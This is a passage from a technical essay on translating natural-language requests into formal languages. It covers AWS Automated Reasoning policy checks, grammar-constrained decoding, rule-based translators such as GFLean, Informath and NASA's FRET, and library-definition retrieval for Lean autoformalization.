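The fixed list for `leaveType` prevents a translator from marking one request as both parental and medical, a contradiction that four separate true-or-false variables would allow without breaking any rule. But a fixed list is wrong for categories that overlap. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives the example of a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher, whom a single `customerType` variable would force into one category. The designer has to know whether the categories overlap. If the company lets employees who fall ill during parental leave convert some of the days to medical leave, a single request can involve both kinds, and this schema cannot describe it.

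The whole-number type for `tenureMonths` causes a less visible problem. The variable counts complete months, so its value is 12 for an employee who has worked for twelve months and three weeks. The rule requires more than 12, so it does not apply to this employee for another week, even though they have already worked for more than 12 months. The rule and the description both come from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, and each looks right when read alone. Writing `>=` would match the English except on the exact anniversary.

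The "if … then" form can also lose part of the meaning. The second rule identifies people who are eligible and never anyone who is not. Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months of service that she qualifies. Nothing in the policy contradicts this, so the solver cannot reject it. An and colleagues use almost the same case in their instructions to the language models they compare with the service. There, the policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and they class the claim that someone with three months qualifies as invalid. Most readers would agree, because they take the sentence to exclude everyone else. A formal policy gives that verdict only if its author states the exclusion, for example with an equality:

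```lisp
(assert (= eligibleForParentalLeave
           (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12))))
```

AWS recommends the "if … then" form for every conditional rule, which makes the omission an easy mistake. But with the equality, someone must edit the rule if the company later adds another route to eligibility, or the old and new rules will contradict each other.

Contradictions arise because all the rules apply at once and none can override another. One airline's refund policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, then later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both passages into unconditional rules, so a question about denied boarding produced a contradiction. The author has to write each exception into the general rule's conditions. A language that supports general rules with exceptions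 could reduce this work. An and colleagues mention Catala, a language for turning statutes into code, as one example. Catala's users write the law directly in the language, while Amazon's service starts from existing documents.

### An easy question and a hard one

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. The translator extracts two premises, `isFullTime` = true and `tenureMonths` = 18, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave` = true. To test whether the claim follows, the solver can add its negation to the rules and premises and check whether they can all be true together. They cannot, so the answer is valid.

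If M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the possible verdicts are:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | M and P allow C to be true or false |
| Impossible | M contradicts P, or the rules contradict each other |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
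| No translations | The variables cannot express some or all of the text |
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the service's limits |

Suppose the question is, "I work four days a week and I've been here for two years. Can I take parental leave?" The description of `isFullTime` refers to hours, but the employee mentioned only days. Four ten-hour days make 40 hours, which is full-time, while four eight-hour days make 32, which is not.

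The service has several language models translate the text independently. The solver then gives each translated claim a confidence score, the share of translations that imply "if P then C" without contradicting P. If two of three models set `isFullTime` to false and one sets it to true, one version scores 2/3 and the other 1/3. In the research version the default threshold is 3/3, so neither passes and the verdict is "translation ambiguous". The service returns the competing versions with a scenario in which they differ. Under the equality rule, the chatbot's "yes" is invalid for the first version and valid for the second.

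This is the right outcome, since the question leaves the hours open. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* likewise found that formalising the same text repeatedly exposes hidden ambiguity. But agreement between models does not show that they are right. Models trained on similar text may all assume that four days means part-time. The confidence would then be 1.0, and an employee who works four ten-hour days would get a firm but wrong refusal.

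The schema would depend less on the models' assumptions if the author added a variable `weeklyHours` and a rule that `isFullTime` is true exactly when `weeklyHours` is at least 40. A translator that finds no hours in the question should leave the new variable unset, and the verdict becomes "satisfiable", with one scenario at 40 hours and one at 32. The chatbot can then ask the employee for her hours. However, the schema now has two variables for closely related ideas, and AWS warns that overlapping variables lead to inconsistent translations, because a model may still set `isFullTime` directly.

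AWS calls the variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If `tenureMonths` is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. AWS gives before-and-after examples but no measurements, though its advice follows from how the system works. The solver treats `isFullTime` as a symbol with no meaning and would calculate the same results if the description meant the opposite. Part of the policy's expertise is therefore in English descriptions that only the translator uses. The translator doesn't need knowledge of employment rules, but it must follow written instructions carefully.

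AWS has started to automate this part of the work too. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces one tool that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites descriptions and types to reduce ambiguous verdicts. Adding "four days a week counts as part-time" to the description would remove the ambiguity in the example, but it would also settle a question of employment policy that the company ought to decide.

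### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a vendor's claim, and the research paper's account is more complicated.

The test started from an existing collection of questions and answers about 59 documents. The researchers created wrong answers by changing correct ones: they removed a necessary condition, reversed the claim or combined contradictory conditions. In the later version, An and colleagues had 377 valid answers and 186 others, and ran each three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Language models wrote all the policy rules for this test and no person corrected them.

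When three translations all had to agree, the service approved 179 answers, of which 169 were valid and 10 were not, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. The paper's headline figure is a soundness of 99.4%, which is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The service declined to approve valid answers in 962 of 1,131 decisions, so its recall was 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

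A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report recall. They argue that a company whose chatbot handles thousands of requests a day wants to know how likely any one of them is to receive a wrong approval, and that an unapproved answer can go to a human or back to the chatbot for revision. That is reasonable for a bank or an airline, but soundness also depends on the mix of answers. Two thirds of the test answers were valid, so they could not be wrongly approved. The service wrongly approved 1.8% of the rest, so soundness would fall closer to 98% if most of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

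Requiring agreement had a large effect on both numbers:

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| The service, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| The service, three translations that agree | 10 | 169 |
| Three language models that read the document and agree | 30 | 366 |

The last row is a comparison without any formal language. It had three times as many wrong approvals as the service and more than twice as many correct ones, so the proportion of approvals that were right was almost the same (92.4%, against 94.4% for the service). On this evidence, unchecked formal rules make the system more cautious, but only slightly more trustworthy when it approves something. When Bayless and colleagues gave language-model judges the generated rules in place of the original document, wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 and correct ones from 304 to 259, so the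 rules had some value even without a solver. The altered answers may not resemble the mistakes that chatbots really make, which An and colleagues list as a limitation.

Human correction seems to matter more. For the airline's refund policy, the researchers compared the automatically generated rules with a version that people had revised over several hours. The revised rules approved 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 others, down from 2. These are small numbers, and the revisers had run about two thirds of the tests while they worked. They also settled some questions that the policy left open, such as what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Bayless and colleagues point out that only people with authority over a policy can say what it was supposed to mean, so a more capable translator would not have helped with these questions.

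A chatbot can also use the verdicts to revise its answers. On six businesses' policies, which people had already refined, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. "Satisfiable" was the most useful of the common verdicts, because its two scenarios show which condition the answer left out. Of the answers that received it, 69% gained approval within five rounds. Only 25% of answers with ambiguous translations did, and An and colleagues found that revising the policy's variables worked better for these. The service itself gave the approvals counted here. On the benchmark, three language models judged the answers after up to ten rounds of revision and disagreed with the service's approval in about 10% of all cases.

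### Blocking illegal text during generation

A language model can write text that is not in the restricted language. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the grammar engine, tracks how the text so far fits the grammar and sets the probability of every token that could not legally come next to zero. The model then chooses from the remaining tokens.

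After `(> tenureMonths`, the leave policy grammar requires a second value to compare. The engine therefore allows a number, a variable or the start of a nested expression, and blocks a closing bracket. This guarantees valid syntax only in finished text, because the model may reach its length limit halfway through an expression.

Ordinary grammars allow any well-formed name where a variable belongs, so the translator could write `(> monthsOfService 12)` even if no variable called `monthsOfService` exists. When the schema is fixed in advance, the designer can prevent this by listing the allowed names in the grammar. That is impossible when the translator introduces names as it writes, as it does when it first turns a handbook into a policy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that if names can be of any length, no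 finite set of grammars prepared beforehand is enough. There are infinitely many sets of names that a text could declare, so a finite set of grammars must treat at least two of them alike, and will then either permit an undeclared name or block a declared one.

Their solution, decode-time grammars, builds part of the grammar while the model writes. The system keeps a table of the available names and their types, and adds each new name the model declares. Where the text needs a name, the system inserts the suitable entries into the grammar as the only names allowed there. In the leave policy, `(>` could be followed only by numerical variables such as `tenureMonths` and `leaveDays`, or by a number or calculation.

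The designer can choose how tight to make each of these places. Zhang and colleagues measure the freedom that remains in bits, by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at every step. A choice between two tokens counts as one bit and a forced token as zero. They varied only what the grammar allowed as the column name in simple database queries in SQL, the standard database language:

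| The grammar accepts | Freedom left (bits) | Queries with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Any well-formed name | 249.8 | 0% |
| Any column in the database | 17.9 | 85% |
| Any column in the relevant table | 13.8 | 100% |
| One fixed text | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the grammar leaves the model no choices, so whoever wrote the grammar has already answered the question. The grammar's writer also supplied part of the answer in the third row. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the grammar already contains the table's name, and the model selects only the column.

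Larger models still invented names in tests of models with between 0.6 billion and 236 billion parameters (weights), but a stricter grammar prevented this kind of error. In TileLang, a specialised language for programming graphics processors, models of 0.6, 20, 27 and 120 billion parameters produced no working programs when the grammar allowed any name for the inputs to an operation. Without constraints, the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote all eight of its attempts as if it were using a similar, older language. With the new grammars, it produced 20 programs without invented names, and 19 of them calculated the right result.

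However, the jump from 0% to 100% exaggerates the practical gain, because forcing a model to fill a gap with any name is harder for it than writing the whole query naturally. On 60 database questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model got 70% right without a constraint. A prompt that listed the relevant table's columns raised this to 93%, and up to four retries after failures gave 90%. The constraint reached 100% with no retries and less text, but slowed generation by 11% to 18% compared with an ordinary grammar engine. A good prompt therefore gives much of the benefit, but only the constraint guarantees that no invented name appears.

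The guarantee matters most where nothing else would catch an error. Zhang and colleagues found that 8 of 11 kinds of error in CMake, a tool for building software, produce no warning, and a misspelled variable silently becomes empty text.

In other languages the constraint can instead hide errors. If an employee asks for a sabbatical, an unconstrained translator might write `leaveType` = SABBATICAL, which the solver would reject as undeclared. A constrained translator must choose from the four listed values and may well pick `PERSONAL`, an error the solver would not catch. AWS recommends adding a value such as `OTHER` to any list that might not cover every case, so that the translator has a valid way to report a poor fit. Zhang and colleagues' system detects when there are no candidates, but it cannot tell a list of wrong candidates from a list of right ones.

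### Small models and formatting

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much a weak model gains from such help, in this case when writing Bash, the command language of Linux systems. The researchers wrote 300 English instructions with two correct commands for each. They ran each model's command and compared its output with that of a correct one, using an automatic comparison that was right for 90% of the pairs they tested. Bash is far from restricted, and the aids only constrained the form of the models' replies or gave them examples. One extracted the command from the first code block in the reply. Another added 25 worked examples to the prompt. A third used constrained decoding to make the reply begin with the name of a real Bash program.

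| Model (billions of parameters) | No aid | Program list | Extraction | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 12% | 19% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 17% | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 46% | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3) | 26% | 6% | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7) | 61% | 8% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-4o (size not public) | 74% | not tested | 73% | 73% |

Extraction, in which a simple program removes extra text from a model's output, helped the small models most and did not help GPT-4o. Westenfelder and colleagues conclude that the main problem for models below 7 billion parameters was that they added explanations or formatting even though the prompt told them not to. With extraction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58%, as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo without any aid. Curation can replace this part of a model's capability with little effort. The rest is harder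 to replace, since the 1-billion-parameter model stayed below 40% with every aid, including extra training.

Constrained decoding helped every Llama model and badly hurt every Qwen model, and the study does not establish why. It had looked promising because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually gave the right program's name a very low probability but completed the command well once given the name. The constraint applied only to the start of the reply and listed at most hundreds of possible programs, so the results provide little evidence about a full grammar for a small language. They do show that a constraint can push a model away from how it normally writes, so anyone who adds one should test it with the particular model.

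### Legal text with the wrong meaning

One task in the Bash study was to delete all the empty folders in a certain directory. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a command that did so and then deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that programs use to discard output, which broke the test system. The whole command was legal Bash. A domain-specific language whose only operation was to delete the empty folders in a named directory could not have expressed the second step, though the model could still have named the wrong directory.

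On a harder set of SQL questions, the smallest model's unconstrained queries ran in 87% of cases and gave the right result in 76%, so 11% ran but answered a different question. Zhang and colleagues also tested a made-up programming library and recorded 15 kinds of error. Their grammars excluded 13 of them, and the other two concerned the meaning of values and the order in which a program must call certain functions. The models made no errors in 18 attempts when they had the library's full documentation, but they did when they had only the list of its names. This fits Amazon's advice about descriptions, since legal names are of little use to a translator that doesn't know what they mean.

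A restricted language can also make a verdict misleading, because the solver checks only the part of a request that was translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The service will probably list "fake" among the words it could not translate, but the company has to read that list.

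Restricting the language makes it easier to check a formal statement by translating it back into words people can read. Cloud systems use small languages for access-control policies, which state who may do what with which data. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain these policies fluently but cannot reason reliably about exactly what they permit, even when the specification is the model's own explanation. The problem is the same whether a person or a model wrote the policy.

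PolicySummarizer works out the set of permitted requests with finite-state automata, simple machines that recognise patterns in text. A language model then turns the result into a readable summary. The tool checks this summary by counting how well the requests it describes match the ones that the policy permits. If the match falls below a threshold that the user sets, the tool shows the exact description instead. In a user study, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of judging a change to a policy rose from 39% to 93%. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because the tool checks its summary by calculation. This check is possible because the policy language is small enough for software to work out everything a policy permits, which is not possible for programs in a general language such as Bash. The reviewer still has to recognise whether the permitted requests are the intended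 ones.

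## Translating by grammar rules without a language model

In the systems described so far, a language model still interprets the request, even where a restricted language limits what the model can write. Grammar rules can instead translate requests in a controlled natural language directly into formal statements, without a model. The same sentence then always gets the same translation, anyone can read the rules, and a sentence outside the grammar produces an error instead of a guess. But people have to phrase their requests the way the grammar expects.

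In *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) classify Mizar and half a dozen other systems for mathematics as rule-based. They consider language models more flexible, because models can pick up details of ordinary wording that experts overlook when writing rules.

### One tree, several languages

Several rule-based translators use Grammatical Framework (GF), a programming language for writing grammars. A GF grammar has an abstract syntax, which lists the kinds of phrase and the ways of combining them, without any actual words. It also has one or more concrete syntaxes, each of which supplies the wording for one language. That language can be English, French or a formal notation. Pathak (2024), in *GFLean*, illustrates this with a toy grammar:

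| Piece of the tree | In English | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| `Nzero x` | x is nonzero | ¬(x = 0) |
| `Greater1 x` | x is greater than 1 | x > 1 |
| `Imp p q` | if p, then q | (p → q) |
| `ForAll x p` | for each x, p | (∀ x, p) |
| `Exists x p` | there exists an x such that p | (∃ x, p) |

To translate a sentence, GF first parses it, which means working out which pieces would produce exactly those words. The sentence "For each x1, there exists an x2 such that if x1 is nonzero, then x2 is greater than 1" gives this tree:

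```
ForAll x1
  Exists x2
    Imp
      Nzero x1
      Greater1 x2
```

GF then writes the tree out using the symbols, which gives `(∀ x1, (∃ x2, (¬(x1 = 0) → x2 > 1)))`. The tree keeps "for each" outside "there exists", so the translation cannot swap the two the way the faulty version of "cyclic" did. A French concrete syntax could use the same tree. GF also includes a basic grammar library for about 40 languages, so an author doesn't have to write rules for things like French adjective endings.

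### From a textbook sentence to Lean

Pathak's translator GFLean turns controlled English into Lean. For example, it accepts the text "Ex. Assume x is an odd integer greater than 3 ..."

GF parses the text into a tree. The tree cannot go straight into Lean, because the phrase "an odd integer greater than 3" packs three facts about x into one noun phrase, and Lean lists them separately. A program written in Haskell therefore rearranges the tree until it corresponds to "Assume x is an integer. Assume x is odd. Assume x is greater than 3." The same step moves quantifiers to the front, so that "every integer greater than 1 is greater than 2" becomes a statement beginning "for every integer x". The program then replaces each English piece with its Lean counterpart, and GF writes out the result:

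```lean
example (x : ℤ) (h40 : odd x) (h27 : x > 3) : x > 2 := sorry
```

The names `h40` and `h27` label the hypotheses, and `sorry` stands for the missing proof, since GFLean translates only statements. The output needs a small change to work with Mathlib, which spells the predicate `Odd`. GFLean never communicates with Lean, so it cannot check whether a name exists.

Users of GFLean cannot rely on their sense of good English to predict which sentences it will accept. It rejects "Assume x is odd and greater than 3" because its grammar allows "and" only between complete statements, so the user has to write "x is odd and x is greater than 3". It also rejects "x and y are odd", which has two subjects, and "x is an odd prime integer", which has two adjectives before the noun. Yet it accepts the ungrammatical "Assume x are an odd integers", because its grammar treats singular and plural forms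 as interchangeable.

These failures are visible, but errors can be harder to notice when the grammar allows two readings of a sentence. In one test, GFLean produced two translations of the same input because its rules can read "not equal to" either as a single phrase or as "not" followed by "equal to". The two translations are equivalent in Lean, so this caused no error. But if the readings differed in meaning, a grammar that always chose the same one would consistently misformalise the sentence for users who meant the other.

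### What the grammars cover

Pathak tested GFLean on the 62 statements in one chapter of an introductory textbook on proofs. It translated 42 of them, or 68%, after what he calls minor rephrasing, but his published inputs show that some of the rephrasing was more than minor. One exercise begins "If exactly two of the three integers x, y, z are even". The grammar cannot express "exactly two", so a person had to do the hardest part of the translation by spelling out the three cases in the input (x and y are even and z is not, and so on).

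All 42 statements concern even and odd numbers or simple inequalities. GFLean's vocabulary has only 19 items, such as "integer", "odd", "less than" and the arithmetic operations. It cannot translate "a group of prime order is cyclic", because it has no word for "group", "prime" or "cyclic". Pathak says that the other 20 statements need more vocabulary and more kinds of sentence. Users cannot add either, because a GF grammar is fixed once the program is running.

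GFLean's input language is a simplified version of ForTheL, a controlled language for mathematics that dates from around 2000. ForTheL allows the combined adjectives and subjects that GFLean rejects, and lets users define new vocabulary as they write. The System for Automated Deduction, a program built around ForTheL, turns ForTheL texts into logical formulas and passes them to automatic provers for checking.

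Naproche, a later system based on ForTheL, shows that a controlled language can express advanced mathematics. Its users have formalised undergraduate group theory up to the Sylow theorems and the opening chapters of a well-known analysis textbook. Peter Koepke has used it for perfectoid rings, which also appear in the Lean definition of perfectoid spaces. But people wrote these texts in the controlled language, so they are weak evidence of how many ordinary sentences it would accept. GFLean's 42 out of 62 is closer to a measure of that, though it comes from a single chapter.

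Informath, a newer system by Aarne Ranta, a leading developer of GF, aims to handle the language mathematicians actually use. In *Symbolic Informalization*, Ranta (2026) reports about 200 grammar rules and a vocabulary of about 4,000 words, almost all with an English form. French, German and Swedish have smaller vocabularies. The rules accept "x and y are even" and "every natural number is even or odd". They are less complete for reading English than for writing it, because ordinary mathematical language has no exact boundary for a grammar to cover.

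### Writing the formal statement back in words

Translating formal statements into ordinary language is easier to cover completely, because a formal language, unlike ordinary language, has an exact definition. This is Informath's main purpose. It first converts code from Lean or another proof assistant into Dedukti, a very simple formal language designed as a common hub. Rules then turn the Dedukti statement into a GF tree, and GF writes the tree out as text. For example, Informath translates one formal statement into three short sentences. The first two introduce the integers a and c and assume that both are odd, and the last is "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b."

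A user can compare this description with the original request without reading any code or trusting a language model. Language models can also describe formal statements, and they do this better than they formalise prose. Weng and colleagues report that the same model was about 70% accurate at turning formal competition problems into prose and 30% accurate at formalising them. Newer models will score higher, but their wrong descriptions are likely to be as fluent as their correct ones. Ranta argues that prose needs the more reliable method because no program can check it, whereas a proof assistant can at least check formal code.

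Ambiguity is a problem in this direction too. When Ranta asked people what "every number is not even" means, some said that no number is even and others said that not all numbers are. Informath avoids such sentences and writes "it is not the case that every number is even" or "every number is odd", depending on the meaning. When a sentence mixes "and" and "or", it can add "either" to show the grouping. It often generates thousands of correct wordings for one statement and ranks them by a penalty score that favours short, unambiguous ones.

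Read-back should help most with mistakes in a statement's logical structure. The faulty theorem about cyclic groups would be read back roughly as "for every x in G there is a g in G such that x is a power of g", and a reader who expected "G is cyclic" would have reason to question the translation. Nearly half of the errors fixed in Formal Conjectures were mistakes in logical structure.

Most of the others came from overlooking how Lean represents something, and read-back would hide many of these. For example, the false Lean statement about n − 1 would come back as "n − 1 is less than n for all natural numbers n", which is almost word for word what the user asked for. The convention that makes the statement false is part of Lean's definition of subtraction, which the sentence doesn't spell out.

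The read-back rules may also leave out information on purpose. Formal equality takes as arguments the two things compared and the type they belong to. English leaves out the type, so Ranta's rules do too. This makes most sentences more natural. But the type can change the answer, as it did for 1 / 2 * 2, and a reader who sees only the equation cannot tell which type was used.

The wording comes from a symbol table, in which people assign a phrase to each formal name. The entry for divisibility is "#1 divides #2", where the numbers refer to the arguments. If someone wrote "#2 divides #1" by mistake, every translated statement about divisibility would be reversed. Informath checks that an entry has the right number and kinds of arguments, but it would miss this mistake because both arguments are numbers. One entry printed in Ranta's paper has a similar mistake, describing congruence as "X is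 congruent to Y modulo X" when the last letter should be Z. Correcting an entry once would fix every later use.

Users can reduce these risks by also reading the definitions. Informath translates these too, including definitions by cases, so a definition of subtraction would show that taking 1 from 0 gives 0. But a user would have to suspect a problem with subtraction before looking it up, and a long statement may depend on dozens of definitions.

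Neither Pathak nor Ranta tested how often readers notice an unfaithful translation this way. Ranta reports the size of the grammar and several case studies, mostly on undergraduate mathematics written directly in Dedukti, but gives no accuracy score. Translating existing libraries is harder. In a case study on a textbook about homotopy type theory, an advanced branch of logic, automatic conversion from the proof assistant Agda produced code so bloated that it was redone by hand. Conversions from Lean are often bloated too, so Informath is not yet a convenient way to read statements that use Mathlib.

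### Requirements for engines and robots

Engineering requirements are a more practical test of rule-based translation than mathematics because they use a narrower range of sentences. In FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), free software from NASA's Ames Research Center, users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. Each sentence has fixed slots for the mode of operation, a condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the required response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. FRET then uses rules to translate the sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

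Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it for a robot that helps people to get dressed. One requirement says that the robot must stop if it loses track of the user. In FRETISH this becomes:

```
Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped
```

FRET turns it into a formula. With the two names shortened to `lost` and `stopped`, it reads:

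```
(G ((!lost & X lost) -> X stopped))
& (lost -> stopped)
```

`G` means "at every moment", `X` means "at the next moment" and `!` means "not". The first part means that whenever tracking is fine at one moment and lost at the next, the robot must be still at that next moment. The last line covers the case where the robot has already lost the user when it starts. A person writing the formula by hand could easily forget this case, but the rules always add it.

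The rules cannot add a meaning that is missing from the English. Another requirement specifies corrective action "in a timely manner", but FRETISH needs a number. An expert who had run dressing experiments chose 30 seconds, while a "timely" response elsewhere in the set became five time steps. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that FRET can expose such gaps but cannot fill them.

A person can also lose part of the meaning while writing the FRETISH sentence. One requirement was that the robot detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy". This became a probability of at least 0.9 that it reports a collision when one threatens. The formula puts no limit on false alarms, so a robot that always reported a collision would satisfy it. Two other requirements were to listen for speech while giving audio feedback and to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same sentence,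 which covered only stopping the feedback.

The project turned 146 English requirements into 117 distinct FRETISH ones in ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert. Much of the reduction came from requirements that were identical once written precisely. FRET can also test whether any system could meet a whole set of requirements. This check exposed a conflict between a rule that the robot must confirm a risky command immediately and a rule that it must first use several forms of communication. The test ran out of time or crashed on some groups of requirements.

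*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports on four earlier projects: an aircraft engine controller with Collins Aerospace, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. Every requirement for the engine, the rover and the arm could be written in FRETISH, as could 121 of the 142 for the ventilator. The 14 original requirements for the engine grew to 42 as discussions and test cases filled in missing detail.

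The lack of quantifiers was a problem, as it was in Amazon's policy language. The engine team needed to refer to every sensor, so they used a naming convention to mean "all". Seven of the rover requirements used stand-in variables, and the researchers added the quantifiers by hand after translation. Someone then has to check the edited formulas, so some of the benefit of translating by rule is lost. Farrell and colleagues also found it awkward to describe changes between operating modes and struggled to attach the translated requirements to the very large engine model.

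FRETISH has its own hidden conventions, such as a default timing of "eventually" when the author gives none. One of the engine requirements, which has no timing, is that the controller shall satisfy its control objectives under sensor faults. Many engineers would take this to mean at all times, but the formula only requires it at some point. FRET shows a diagram and a written explanation of each requirement to help users notice such conventions. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) also describes a simulator for trying requirements out.

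Industrial users seem to find FRETISH easy. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the industrial partner on the engine project calls the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the English and the tool "very easy to use". This feedback comes from one partner who worked alongside the researchers, and most published accounts come from specialists in formal methods. The feedback fits the robot project, where the recorded difficulties were mainly in deciding what the requirements meant.

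### Letting a model do the rewording

Translating with a grammar takes no judgement, but people must first write its rules and vocabulary, and each user must phrase requests in the permitted words. This is a reasonable trade-off for FRET, because the same sentence form works for both engines and robots and each project supplies its own names. Mathematics, however, keeps adding vocabulary. Pathak counted about 76,000 definitions in Mathlib in March 2024, compared with GFLean's 19 vocabulary items. Informath narrows the gap by building terms such as "vector space" from single words, but its users must still specify which phrase corresponds to which formal name.

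A language model could take over part of this work. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) suggests that a model should turn ordinary English into FRETISH and leave the translation into logic to FRET. It reports that in one project this was significantly more accurate than translating English directly into temporal logic. The paper gives no figure, and its own contribution is an extension of FRET to probabilities, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

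People can also read the intermediate sentence, so an engineer can see that the model has written "within 30 seconds" for "timely" and object before the rules produce a formula. By contrast, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model write the formula itself, with a step-by-step explanation in English. The explanation may help, but it comes from the same model, so a misreading of the request could appear in both the formula and the explanation.

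Pathak proposes the reverse order, in which the model formalises the request without restrictions and grammar rules translate the result back into English for the user to compare with the request. The user then doesn't need to learn a controlled language. Pathak also thinks this removes the need for a domain expert, which seems too optimistic, because someone still has to recognise when a familiar sentence relies on an unusual convention.

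Ranta suggests having language models draft the symbol tables and people check them. A table has a fixed number of entries to check, while a model that translates every request keeps producing new text. He also mentions letting a language model choose among Informath's wordings. The chosen wording could be clumsy but not unfaithful, because the rules generate every candidate from the same formal statement.

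The further a request is from the controlled language, the more capable the rewording model has to be. Splitting "x is odd and greater than 3" into two short statements requires very little capability. Unpacking "exactly two of the three integers are even" requires some logic, and a model that missed one of the cases would still produce a sentence that the grammar accepts.

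## Translating with a language model that looks up definitions

A language model can also do the whole translation, which lets people phrase their requests as they like. Before the model writes the formal statement, a search program finds the library definitions that the statement will probably need and adds them to the model's prompt. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) named this search task "dependency retrieval" in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*. An ideal search returns every definition that the correct formal statement uses and no others.

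Looking up definitions helps because models misremember their names. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked five general-purpose models to list the Mathlib definitions that various statements needed, in *Improving Autoformalization Using Direct Dependency Retrieval*. Between 21% and 39% of the names did not exist, depending on the model and the difficulty of the statements. A model may also have learned names that Mathlib has since changed, and it can't know a library that appeared after its training.

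### From a request to a list of definitions

*DRIFT* (Zhang, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with four steps. First, a language model splits the request into single concepts and guesses how each would be written in Lean. For "a group of prime order is cyclic", it might list "a group", "a prime number p", "the number of elements in a group" and "a cyclic group", with guesses such as `Nat.Prime p` and `IsCyclic G`. A slightly wrong guess can still be useful, because its only purpose is to help the search. In the tests, the models listed about six concepts per request.

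Second, the system searches the library for each concept. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns any piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The system computes a vector for every object in the library in advance. It then compares the concept's vector q with each library vector p:

```
similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)
```

Here q · p means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If q is (3, 4), a library vector (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and (0, 2) scores 8/10, or 0.8, so the search returns (4, 3). DRIFT keeps the best match for each concept and removes duplicates.

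An encoder trained on ordinary text is bad at finding definitions, because the theorems most similar to a request are rarely what the translator needs. For example, a request to prove that no group with 2,907 elements is simple resembles other theorems about groups of a given size, but the translator needs the definitions of "group", "finite" and "simple". Liu and colleagues tested a widely used encoder on ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. The encoder's first five results contained only 2% of the needed definitions. After they trained it on Mathlib's theorems paired with the definitions each one uses, the share rose to 36%.

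Third, DRIFT looks for existing theorems that use the definitions it found. It picks the theorem that uses the most of them, then the one that uses the most of those still missing, and so on, up to three theorems. It breaks ties by choosing the theorem closest to the request. Fourth, the model receives the definitions, the example theorems and the original request, and writes the formal statement.

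On ProofNet, splitting the request with GPT-4.1 raised the share of needed definitions that DRIFT's encoder found from 17% to 34%, and the share of its results that were needed from 12% to 22%. Liu and colleagues' encoder reached 34% and 23% on the same exercises without splitting, so on familiar mathematics the extra step only made up for a weaker encoder. Splitting helped less on ConNF, a library that neither encoder had seen in training, where it raised the share of needed definitions that DRIFT's encoder found from 32% to 41%. Even without splitting, DRIFT's encoder did much better there than Liu and colleagues', which found 18%.

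These percentages count only the definitions in one reference translation, and another faithful translation might use different ones. The search also can't return a definition the library lacks, though some systems write missing definitions themselves.

### How much is left to choose

With a library, the translator chooses definitions instead of writing them. Identifying one object in a library of N would take roughly log₂ N bits, or yes-or-no answers, if all were equally likely. A ProofNet exercise needs an average of 3.39 definitions from Mathlib, in which Liu and colleagues counted 243,797 objects. A ConNF statement needs an average of 3.92 from a library of 1,348.

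```
ProofNet:  3.39 × log₂ 243,797  ≈  3.39 × 17.9  ≈  61 bits
ConNF:     3.92 × log₂ 1,348    ≈  3.92 × 10.4  ≈  41 bits
```

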